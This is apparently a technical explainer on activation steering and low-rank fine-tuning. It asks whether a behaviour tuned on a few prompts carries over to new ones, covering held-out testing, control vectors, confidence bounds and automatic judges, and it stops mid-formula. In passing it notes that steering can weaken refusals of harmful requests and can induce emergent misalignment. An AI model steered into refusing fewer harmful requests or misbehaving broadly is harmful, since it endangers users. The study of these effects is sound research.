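# Whether behaviours tuned into a language model on a few prompts carry over to new prompts

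## How a model is steered, and what carrying over means

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. Fine-tuning changes behaviour by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Researchers have used both methods to make models more honest or less flattering, and to change their tone or the language they write in. Either method can use just a handful of prompts, and sometimes only one.

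Developers fit a steering change on a few prompts, and the model then runs with it on thousands of inputs that nobody has checked. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that developers will often apply steering under instructions and user messages unlike those they fitted it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, say that a change that works for one kind of input may not work reliably for another, a known weakness of the method. A behaviour carries over if it appears on prompts that were not used in the fitting and the text still makes sense.

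### From text to activations

A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "cat", which becomes token 1777. The language model looks up each token's number in a table and gets a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes some of the token's meaning and grammar.

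The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

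Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, so they differ from one prompt to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. Tan and colleagues and Braun both study Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model with 32 layers that carries 4,096 numbers per token position from each layer to the next.

A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. If h(0) is the vector from the lookup table, the stream after layer ℓ is

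h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of [attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k].

(The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Anything added to this sum at one layer stays in it through all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

### The steering operation

Steering adds one more term to the sum. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes

h ← h + λv

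where v is the steering vector and λ, the steering strength, is a single multiplier. At λ = 0 the model runs as usual. Larger values push further in the direction of v, and negative values push the other way. Braun makes the addition at layer 13, at every step of generation, whereas Tan and colleagues make it at the last token position and vary λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Strengths do not compare across methods: Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found that on two of their three models one type of vector needed roughly twenty times the strength of another for a similar effect.

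Following the sum up to the last layer, N, shows why carrying over is an open question at all. The steered stream there equals

h(N) + λv + the sum, over the layers after the steered one, of Δ(k)

where Δ(k) is the change in layer k's output that results from its changed input. The term λv is identical on every prompt. The Δ terms are not, because they depend on what the stream already held. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) puts the same point generally: a fixed vector can serve in many contexts, but its effect depends on the hidden state it meets and on the computation that follows. A fit on three prompts therefore tests the Δ terms on three prompts only.

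### Three ways to obtain a change

Suppose someone wants a model to answer in German and has three cooking questions in English: how long to boil an egg, what can replace butter in a cake, and how to keep rice from sticking.

The cheapest method is averaging. For each question xᵢ the experimenter writes a German answer yᵢ⁺ and an English answer yᵢ⁻, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the chosen layer. The mean-difference vector is the average gap:

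v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

with n = 3 here. Since both answers in a pair are about eggs, or about rice, most of the subject matter cancels. What remains is everything that separates the German answers from the English ones. That includes the language, but if the German answers also happen to be shorter, or give weights in grams where the English ones give cups, the vector contains those differences too. Tan and colleagues guard against one accident of this type. Their model chooses between options "A" and "B", and they randomise which letter stands for the target behaviour, so that the vector does not simply encode a letter.

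An early method, Activation Addition, could work from a single contrasting pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs (hundreds, according to Braun), which gives a cleaner estimate of the direction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) also describes the averaged vectors as more robust.

The second method dispenses with the contrast and searches for the vector directly. The experimenter freezes the model, adds a trial vector, measures how improbable the model finds the desired German answers, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make them more probable. Formally, the optimised vector is the v that minimises

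−Σ log p(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ, with v added to the activations).

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built one of their vectors this way for a three-million-parameter model that solves arithmetic puzzles. They optimised it to raise the probability of correct final answers, but adding it while the model worked through puzzles did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. Correct arithmetic is surely a harder target than German, and the model is very small, so the result is weak evidence about larger models and simpler behaviours. It does mean that measuring a fall in loss is not a substitute for reading what the model writes.

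The third method changes weights. In Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the authors leave a weight matrix W frozen and train a small addition to it, so that the matrix in use becomes

W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows, and r, the rank, is small. Such an addition is an adapter. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of one means 8,192 trainable numbers where the full matrix has almost 17 million. Given an input x, the layer now computes Wx + BAx, and the added part varies with x, whereas a steering vector adds the same λv every time.

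That extra freedom involves a trade-off, which Braun describes for steering methods in general. A very simple change may be unable to express the behaviour, while a flexible one can match a small sample in many ways that fail on other prompts. The second failure is overfitting, where success on the tuning prompts depends on their particular features.

### Tuning, held-out and shifted prompts

Tuning prompts are all the prompts that played any part in choosing the change. The three cooking questions qualify. If the experimenter then tries ten strengths on twenty more cooking questions and keeps the best strength, those twenty are tuning prompts too, even though no vector was computed from them. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) sets the strengths of its topic and language vectors on a separate set of 50 prompts, which are tuning prompts by this definition. In *Does Steering Break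 Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) select each method's strength on the full set of English prompts that they also use for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it is.

Held-out prompts, such as "How do I thicken a soup?", are of the same kind as the tuning prompts but were not used for fitting or selection. Shifted prompts were not used for these either, and they also differ in kind from the tuning prompts. Examples are a question about why leaves turn red, the egg question in Italian, and the egg question with an instruction to reply only in English. Tan and colleagues create shifts of the last kind by inserting text that encourages or discourages the target behaviour.

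Even with plenty of training data, success on held-out prompts is poor grounds for expecting success on shifted ones. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimised a steering vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of a numerical task. The vector worked on new examples of the same kind, but failed when the input integers were spelled out as English words, even though the numbers and the correct outputs stayed the same.

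### On-behaviour and coherent

An output counts as carry-over only if it is both on-behaviour, meaning that it shows the target behaviour, and coherent, meaning that it is fluent and answers the prompt the model was given. An output can easily meet one requirement without the other, as some invented answers to the egg question show.

| Output | On-behaviour (German)? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| "Kochen Sie das Ei acht Minuten." (Boil the egg for eight minutes.) | Yes | Yes |
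| "Boil the egg for eight minutes." | No | Yes |
| "Das Ei das Ei das Ei das Ei" (The egg the egg the egg the egg) | Yes | No |
| "Der Zug nach Hamburg fährt um neun." (The train to Hamburg leaves at nine.) | Yes | No |

The train sentence is flawless German, so it would pass both a language detector and a fluency check. Only comparing it with the question reveals the problem.

Fan and colleagues label each steering attempt by both requirements. An attempt under-steers if the concept is missing from the answer, succeeds if the answer addresses the prompt and shows the concept, and over-steers if the model no longer addresses the prompt coherently. One of their concepts is the use of emojis, and the over-steered answer to "What is machine learning?" is a long row of them. As strength grew, the same pattern recurred across 150 concepts and 50 prompts, with under-steering falling steadily, over-steering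 rising steadily, and success rising and then declining. Average success ranged from about 11 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were much too weak or much too strong, so they are a poor guide to what a well-chosen strength can achieve.

In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Gurgurov and colleagues steer models towards 32 languages, including German, and score separately whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant to the question. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, 2FR/(F + R), where F is the share of outputs in the target language and R is the relevance score. A model that always produced German but scored only 0.1 for relevance would get 0.18 from the harmonic mean, compared with 0.55 from an ordinary average. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mean-difference steering towards German scored 95.4 out of 100 at its best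 setting, though strong steering at early layers severely damaged coherence. So a single added vector can make a model answer in German, as in the cooking example, but Gurgurov and colleagues averaged over ten million tokens per language, far more text than the three questions in that example.

### What can happen on a new prompt

In the best case, the change carries over and the model answers the soup question sensibly in German, and perhaps the question about leaves too. Success on the soup question alone supports only the narrower claim that the behaviour carries over to other cooking questions.

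The change may also work only on the tuning prompts. An optimised vector might raise the probability of those three German answers through something specific to them, such as their opening words, while the model still answers the soup question in English.

Steering may also work on some prompts and reverse on others. Tan and colleagues measure this with steerability, the slope of a behaviour score against steering strength. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that steering produces the opposite of the intended change. For example, steering towards German might make the model answer in English a question it would otherwise have answered in German. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. An average over prompts can hide this, because strong effects in both directions can still produce a modest positive mean.

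A change can also spread too widely. The model might answer in German even when a user has asked for a letter in English. This is a failure only if the experimenter meant to exclude such requests, so the experimenter has to define the intended scope beforehand. Traits that nobody targeted can change too. Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A more alarming example is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) attributes it to steering.

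Finally, the change may damage the text even when the behaviour persists. Yang and colleagues found that on shifted prompts the target concept often still appeared, but relevance and fluency fell.

Which of these happens depends partly on the strength, λ. Fan and colleagues found that the range of strengths that works varies widely between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. A vector that points in the right direction can therefore still fail on a new question, because the strength that worked for the questions about eggs and rice is too weak or too strong for the new one.

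## Tests that separate a general behaviour from a fit to the tuning prompts

Suppose that with the vector fitted on the three cooking questions, the model answers all three sensibly in German. A general tendency to answer in German would explain this, but so would several less interesting explanations. We can't distinguish these explanations using the tuning prompts alone, because they all predict the same three answers.

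### Rival explanations of a success

The vector may only have memorised the answers it was tuned on. An optimised vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and gradient descent uses them to fit only three answers. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of search for single vectors that make a frozen model reproduce a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and up to 792 tokens when the text was a string of random words that no model could have predicted. The study placed the vector in front of the text as an input instead of adding it to activations at a middle layer, so the exact figures may not hold for steering. But three short German answers total perhaps fifty tokens, so limited capacity is unlikely to prevent memorisation.

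The tuning answers may also share a format. If all three are polite commands ("Kochen Sie", "Nehmen Sie", "Waschen Sie"), the vector may only promote polite commands, which suit recipes but few other answers. Similarly, if the tuning answers in a multiple-choice test are all B, the vector may only promote the letter B.

A vector may appear to work by luck if the experimenter tried many and kept the one that worked. It may also work by disrupting the model in general, since any large enough addition to the activations does this, and disruption alone can produce some behaviours. Adding a random vector is very unlikely to make a model write in German, but it could easily make the model refuse less often, state more falsehoods or pick the less usual of two options.

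Finally, the model may show a related behaviour that happens to match the intended one on the tuning prompts, such as answering in any language except that of the question.

| Explanation | What it predicts beyond the tuning prompts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | Sensible German answers to new questions | All of those below |
| Memorised continuation | Advice about eggs in reply to other questions, or no change | Held-out and unrelated prompts |
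| Shared format or answer token | Success only in the same format or with the same letter | Paraphrases, new formats, reassigned letters |
| Lucky selection | A success rate no better than a useless vector's | New prompts, after the choice is final |
| General disruption | Similar effects from random vectors and from the reversed vector | Control vectors, reversed sign, unrelated prompts |
| Neighbouring behaviour | English answers to German questions | Prompts on which the two behaviours differ |

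### Separate prompts for choosing and for testing

An experimenter who fits one vector at each layer of a 32-layer model has 32 candidates. Suppose they are all useless, but that a useless vector passes a check on one prompt 10 per cent of the time, because the check is lenient or the model sometimes shows the behaviour anyway. If the candidates pass or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is

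1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97.

On average about three will pass, so the experimenter will have a "best layer" to report. Trying several strengths gives each layer more chances to pass.

Now require a vector to pass on five independent held-out prompts. A useless one does so with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the probability that any of the 32 does is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³² ≈ 0.0003,

which is about 0.03 per cent. Vectors from neighbouring layers resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together, so 97 per cent is probably too high for a real search. The figure of 0.03 per cent cannot be too low for that reason, but it depends heavily on the independence of the prompts. If the five prompts are rewordings of one question, a vector that passes on one will probably pass on all, and the figure climbs back towards 97 per cent.

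Testing all 32 vectors on the five prompts and keeping the best one would also make those prompts tuning prompts. Choosing one vector first and testing only that one cuts the chance of a false success to 0.001 per cent.

Tan and colleagues used 40 per cent of each dataset to compute the vector, 10 per cent to choose the layer and 50 per cent for the test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, went further by fixing the layer and strength before the held-out tests and never choosing again after a failure. Choosing another vector whenever a test fails amounts to selecting on the test set.

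A behaviour tuned on only a few prompts should still be tested on many, because test prompts take less work to prepare. Each prompt used to optimise a vector needs a German answer as a target, while a test prompt needs only a question and someone to check the reply.

### How much twenty successes prove

If a vector works on 20 of 20 held-out prompts, its true success rate on prompts of that kind may still be well below 100 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the rate p at which twenty straight successes would happen only one time in twenty:

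p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

Twenty successes on twenty new prompts put the lower confidence bound on the success rate at 86 per cent, which is compatible with failure on about one new prompt in seven. A single failure among the twenty lowers the bound to 78 per cent. With no failures, three prompts give a bound of 37 per cent and five give 55 per cent, while a bound of 95 per cent requires 59.

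The usual error bar hides this uncertainty when every prompt passes, because its formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n the number of prompts, then gives zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes this point and recommends other intervals for small tests, including a Bayesian one. If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, the Bayesian lower limit for 20 passes out of 20 is 87 per cent, so the choice among sensible methods makes little difference here.

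Near-duplicate prompts make far more difference. "How long do I boil an egg?" and "For how many minutes should an egg boil?" are almost the same prompt, and a vector that works on one will very likely work on the other, so the second success adds little. Take twenty prompts that are really four questions in five wordings each. If the wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the experiment has four observations, and the lower bound drops from 86 to 47 per cent. For intermediate cases a common approximation to the effective number of prompts is

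n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the twenty prompts are worth about seven.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error. One would expect a standard error that large from about a ninth as many independent questions. Miller's correction is calculated from the differences between individual scores and their average, so it also gives a standard error of zero when every prompt passes. In a test of twenty prompts, it is safer to count distinct questions than prompts.

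### Control vectors

The simplest way to check whether a steering vector works by disrupting the model generally is to replace it with a random vector of the same norm (length). If the random vector produces the behaviour just as often, the steering vector's direction is irrelevant. In *Angular Steering* (2025), random directions used as a control had little or no effect in five of six models.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may still be too weak a comparison, because a model can react strongly to some directions and barely to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales each random vector until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts as much as the steering vector does. In the paper's main test, of a vector meant to make a model less inclined to agree with the user, these scaled random vectors produced about a quarter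 of the steering vector's average effect, and an experimenter without this control would have attributed that quarter to the concept.

Beating random vectors is also a weaker test than it sounds. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the steering vector is compared only with directions almost unrelated to it. Luo and colleagues found that vectors only loosely aligned with their steering vector, at a cosine of about 0.3, had nearly three quarters of its effect. Beating random vectors therefore shows that the effect depends on direction, but not that it requires this particular one.

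A stricter control rebuilds a mean-difference vector from the same examples with shuffled labels. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to subtract the English activations from the German ones or the other way round:

v_shuffled = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, with each εᵢ randomly +1 or −1,

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i. The experimenter then rescales the result to the original norm. The texts and the procedure stay the same, and only the consistent link with German disappears. Yang and colleagues use a similar control, in which they divide the training examples into two groups at random.

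This control does not work with very few pairs. Three pairs allow only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs, one of which reproduces the steering vector and another its exact reverse. A worthless vector would therefore rank first by chance one time in eight. To bring that chance below the conventional 5 per cent, an experimenter needs at least five pairs, which give 32 patterns.

Shuffled vectors can resemble the original even with many pairs. Luo and colleagues used 128 pairs, and a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. If the difference vectors from individual pairs lie mostly along one line, their sum with random signs will too, and rescaling restores its length. If a shuffled vector works, the reason may be that it still points partly in the original direction, which is why Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the comparison.

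An optimised vector may have been trained without pairs, so there may be nothing to shuffle. A comparable check runs the same optimisation on target answers that have no behaviour in common. If the loss falls just as far, a low loss is only weak evidence that the original vector captured a behaviour such as answering in German. For weight changes, the entries themselves can be shuffled. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) randomly rearranged the entries of a published weight edit, which preserved the edit's size but removed its benefit.

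Reversing the sign of the steering vector takes less work than any of these tests. At modest steering strengths λ, the change in a behaviour score is roughly aλ + bλ². Changing the sign of λ reverses the first term but not the second, and damage to the model would show up in the second. Averaging the changes at +λ and −λ gives bλ², and half the difference between them gives aλ. When Raj steered for and against hallucination in free text, both signs raised the hallucination score by about the same amount, so the first term was close to zero.

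Each direction of the vector has to be tested on questions where it could change the answer. If a model already answers the egg question in English, the question cannot show whether the reversed vector makes English more likely. That requires questions the model would otherwise answer in German. A failed reversal is also weaker evidence against an optimised vector than against a mean-difference vector, because the optimisation used only the positive direction.

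### Prompts on which the explanations disagree

Paraphrases test whether success depends on the exact wording. Yang, Huang and colleagues, for instance, tested their trained adapters on sentence templates that were not in the training data. Ten paraphrases of the egg question can rule out a dependence on its opening words, but they don't test whether the behaviour carries over to other subjects.

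Ambiguous prompts allow either behaviour. "Winter in Hamburg" is equally good English and German, so an unsteered model might continue in either language, and the prompt has no cue that could explain the result. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a version for translation, in which the prompt lists English words with their Spanish translations swapped, so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The prompt keeps all the words but no longer demonstrates the task. If the model translates correctly once the experimenter adds the vector, the task must have come from the vector. Such prompts can reveal a weak effect, but they are a poor measure of strength, because changing the output is much easier when the prompt favours neither behaviour than when it is in plain English.

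A behaviour score can sometimes be interpreted in two ways. Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors meant to favour factual truth over agreement with the user. When a user asserts something false, correcting the facts also means contradicting the user, so they paired every prompt with a version in which the user is right. In three of four comparisons, steering raised the score when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right, which looks more like general contrariness than respect for facts. In the German example, asking questions in German and in French would similarly show whether the model merely avoids the language of the question.

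Unrelated prompts, such as a sum or a request for a limerick, can expose two faults. If a model tuned on prompts about eggs answers a sum with advice about eggs, this suggests that it memorised its tuning answers. A wrong total suggests that tuning disrupted its existing abilities. Yang, Huang and colleagues saw a version of memorisation when their adapters applied a learned solution template to questions of another type.

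One comparison is to remove the vector and add "Answer in German" to the prompt, which shows whether the model can produce the behaviour on the test prompts. If the instruction works on 19 of 20 prompts and the vector on 12, the prompts don't explain the vector's failures. If both fail on the same prompts, the problem is probably in the prompts or the check. Yang and colleagues' comparison of steering methods includes both a fixed instruction and one that a language model writes for each concept as baselines.

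### Averages and answer tokens

If steering raises a score by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 2 on four, the average change is +1, the same as if all ten had risen by 1. Reporting the share of anti-steerable prompts, those on which steering lowers the score, distinguishes the two cases and takes no extra work. Luo and colleagues also set a requirement for the seventh-smallest of 128 individual effects, so a high average is not enough if the weakest effects are poor.

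Scores on answer tokens can look good even when a model has stopped answering the question. A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" without letting the model write anything. Raj rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a steered model gives A a probability of 0.0002 and B 0.0001, with nearly all the rest going to the first word of a rambling sentence. The rescaled score for A is 0.67, although the model would almost never begin its response with either token.

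The score can also change a lot without changing the model's answer. If the target option starts 5 logits behind its rival (logits are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities) and steering narrows the gap to 2, the target's share of the probability between the two rises from under 1 per cent to 12 per cent. Steerability looks high, but the model still prefers the rival.

A steering vector computed from multiple-choice prompts may favour the letter that labels an answer, whatever the answer means. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by computing a vector while the target answer has one letter, such as C, then reassigning the letters without changing the vector. On a dataset of social norms, steering favoured the original letter more than the original answer. Randomising the letters during fitting does not fully solve the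 problem, since Tan and colleagues did so and still found the model easier to steer when the target answer had one of the two letters than when it had the other.

Free-text answers can fail in ways that a single-token test cannot detect. Small errors can accumulate from token to token, and a few of Raj's steered answers did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. Whether a vector appears to work can also depend on the format. Gao and colleagues found that a published refusal vector raised the answer-token score without increasing refusals in free text, whereas a flattery vector increased flattery in free text without raising the answer-token score.

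### Automatic judges

Somebody has to read free text, and researchers mostly give the job to another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the judge's mistakes do to a success rate. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a real success, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a real failure. The expected reported rate is

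p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

In their example the judge wrongly accepts 30 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successes, so p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A vector that never works scores 30 per cent. One that works a fifth of the time scores 42 per cent, and a perfect one only 90. Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

for which people have to label some of the outputs, so that the experimenter can estimate q₀ and q₁. In one of their cases it takes about 200 labelled outputs to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

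The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled outputs and the rest, and steering can change them. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 5 per cent of failures in ordinary text but 30 per cent in garbled text, because stray German words mislead it. If every output is a failure, a vector that only garbles the text will then appear to raise the success rate from 5 to 30 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for different models, and the same warning applies to a model with and without steering. People should therefore label both steered and unsteered outputs, including some at the highest steering strength in the experiment.

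Judges err much more often on some behaviours than on others. Refusals are easy to judge. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the judge agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 answers. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), which sorts outputs into normal, on-concept and corrupted, was right 94 per cent of the time. Tone is harder, and in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) agreement with human annotators fell to 55 per cent on the label "informal". Luo and colleagues' judge fell short of the accuracy they had set in advance, even though three human raters almost never disagreed about the same answers.

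Simple rules do not settle how many answers are refusals. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge counted 46.3 per cent of the answers to a set of harmless requests as refusals, while a search for stock refusal phrases counted 34.4 per cent. The search can miss polite evasions that contain no stock phrase, so the lower figure is not clearly more accurate.

High agreement between a judge and human raters can mislead when nearly all outputs belong to one class. Luo and colleagues' raters found 1,367 of 1,368 answers coherent. A judge that called every answer coherent would have agreed with them almost perfectly, but it would never detect a vector that makes the text incoherent.

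*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that in steering research one model often both writes and grades the outputs, so a separate judge is preferable. Raj hides from the judge which model wrote an answer and whether it was steered. Gao and colleagues take the median of three judges, and Yang and colleagues ask the judge about the concept, relevance and fluency separately.

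## Theory: why a vector fitted on few prompts might work on others

Tests like these can show that a vector works on new prompts, but not why. For the vector from the three cooking questions to work on a question about leaves, two independent conditions must hold: the model must represent "answer in German" in much the same way for both subjects, and three questions must be enough to find that representation.

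### One direction for every context

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so moving an activation along a concept's direction adds more of that concept. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which this is roughly true of some concepts, from a strong version, in which it is true of nearly all of them. Steering on new prompts depends on the direction being the same in every context, a property Braun calls universality.

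Let s(h) be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the answer will be in German, when the activation at the steered layer is h. For a small steering strength λ,

s(h + λv) ≈ s(h) + λ ∇s(h)·v,

where the gradient ∇s(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest from h. Every smooth function looks like this close enough to a given point. If a weak push along v makes German more likely on the egg question, we learn only that ∇s(h)·v is positive at that question's activation. This is local linearity. Under global linearity the gradient would be the same everywhere, and success on one prompt would guarantee the same effect on all others.

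Tan and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from tests on the same kind of data used to find the direction, and therefore supports only local linearity. They argue that steering vectors can generalise well only if representations are globally linear. Even global linearity may not be enough, because the concepts a model represents linearly may not be ones that people recognise or steering methods can extract. Their condition is slightly too strict, since the German answer will appear as long as ∇s(h)·v is large enough on the new prompt, even if its value was different on the old one. But local linearity doesn't guarantee that the two values will even have the same sign.

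A local direction can fail badly on the days of the week. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent the days in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, each step from one day to the next is turned about 51 degrees from the step before. A vector fitted on the step from Monday to Tuesday then has a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, but −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, which points in nearly the opposite direction. Averaging over more examples doesn't help, because the seven steps around the circle add up to zero.

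A classifier that can detect a concept in the activations is also weak evidence of a common direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear classifier can separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions, and English answers on every subject lie near (0, 0), German cooking answers near (2, 0) and German science answers near (0, 2). The rule x + y > 1 identifies every German answer, but the vector from English to German for cooking is roughly perpendicular to the one for science.

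There are still reasons to expect some universality. Braun notes that networks consist largely of linear maps, which pass directions on with little distortion, and that the rescaling between layers may favour representations that depend more on direction than on length. Researchers have also found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and steering along them changes the corresponding behaviour. However, Braun thinks the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind these language models. In some experiments with small recurrent networks, different distances along one direction represented different classes, so steering more strongly would have changed the meaning instead of intensifying it.

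*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation space is flat. For each of four concepts, it fitted a curved surface to a model's activations and compared distances along the surface with straight-line distances for 500 random pairs of points. In a flat space the two distances would be nearly equal, but the distance along the surface was often much longer, and the ratio between the two differed between concepts. By design, the method lengthens paths through regions where the fitted surface is uncertain, so part of the extra length may come from sparse data.

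More worryingly, a direction that separates true from false answers in one context can reverse in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to distinguish true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. When the prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave a few reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Because the direction might have represented only the answer the model was expected to give, the team refitted it with opposite-day prompts among the training data. The new direction still reversed after role-play conversations, for instance about whether the model was conscious, but only on questions related to the conversation. General science questions kept roughly the same scores.

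Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They steered at different token positions from those where they had measured factuality, so this does not directly confirm that the reversed direction caused the reversed effect. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters showed little change. But adding one new context to the training data did not make the direction valid in every other context. If a concept's representation varies with the input, no single vector can be right for every context, as *MetaSteer* argues.

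*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a steered activation almost surely matches none that any prompt would produce. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so their activations are isolated points, and nearly any shift, however small, will miss them. This means that a direction with the same meaning across all real prompts could still lose that meaning at steered activations, though the theorem doesn't imply that the steered model will behave strangely.

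### How averaging reduces noise

Suppose that a universal direction for German does exist. The next problem is to estimate it from n pairs of answers. Write the activation difference for pair i as

dᵢ = μ + εᵢ,

where μ is the true difference between answering in German and in English, and the noise εᵢ is everything else that distinguishes the two answers to question i. Assume that the noise terms are independent and average out to zero, and let τ² be their total variance, summed over all coordinates. The mean-difference vector is then v = μ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the n noise terms and has an expected squared length of τ²/n.

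The cosine between v and μ is v·μ / (‖v‖‖μ‖). If the noise spreads over many dimensions, very little of it lies along μ, so v·μ is close to ‖μ‖². The rest of the noise is perpendicular to μ, and by Pythagoras ‖v‖² is close to ‖μ‖² + τ²/n. Therefore

cos(v, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + τ²/(n‖μ‖²)).

Take τ² = 9‖μ‖², so that the noise in a single pair is typically three times as long as the difference we want. One pair gives a cosine of 0.32, and the three cooking questions give 0.50. Nine pairs give 0.71, 36 give 0.89 and 81 give 0.95. Turned round, the formula says that a cosine of c takes

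n ≈ (τ²/‖μ‖²) · c²/(1 − c²)

pairs. If the noise in each pair were only as long as μ, five pairs would be enough for a cosine of 0.91. The number of prompts that counts as "few" therefore depends on how strongly the concept stands out from everything else in the pairs.

The approximation is good when the noise spreads evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. In the example, one pair's noise along μ would then be about 5 per cent of μ's length. Real noise probably concentrates in far fewer dimensions, so the cosine from a single pair could be well above or below 0.32. Near-duplicate questions also break the assumption of independence, so n should be the effective number of independent pairs.

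Even with a cosine of 0.32, v contains the whole of μ, plus noise three times as long. The damage depends on how much that noise affects the model. If it has little effect, v will work about as well as μ. Luo and colleagues found that vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to their steering vector had nearly three quarters of its effect, which suggests that a rough direction can be enough. But the noise in a real pair is not random. It might include the tone of one answer or its advice about salt, and either may affect the model strongly.

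Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, checked a similar relationship on artificial activations. They built these from known directions, so they could compare each mean-difference vector with the true direction. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes, much like ‖μ‖²/τ². It had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The number of other active directions mattered much less, and overlap between directions hardly mattered.

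The cosine is an imperfect measure of how well a vector will steer. Yao and colleagues point out that computing a cosine requires choosing a geometry, which the linear representation hypothesis does not specify. The usual cosine weights all 4,096 coordinates equally, but the later layers may respond strongly to some and barely to others, so a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to μ need not have 90 per cent of its effect.

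### Errors that every pair shares

The derivation assumed that the noise averages out to zero. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the stricter condition behind it in describing a concept's direction as the difference between pairs that vary in that concept alone. Real pairs seldom meet this condition. In the cooking example, the switch from cups to grams could be part of every difference. Write

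dᵢ = μ + b + εᵢ,

where b is the shared spurious component. As n grows, the mean-difference vector approaches μ + b instead of μ. If b is perpendicular to μ and equally long, then

cos(v, μ) ≈ 1 / √(2 + τ²/(n‖μ‖²)),

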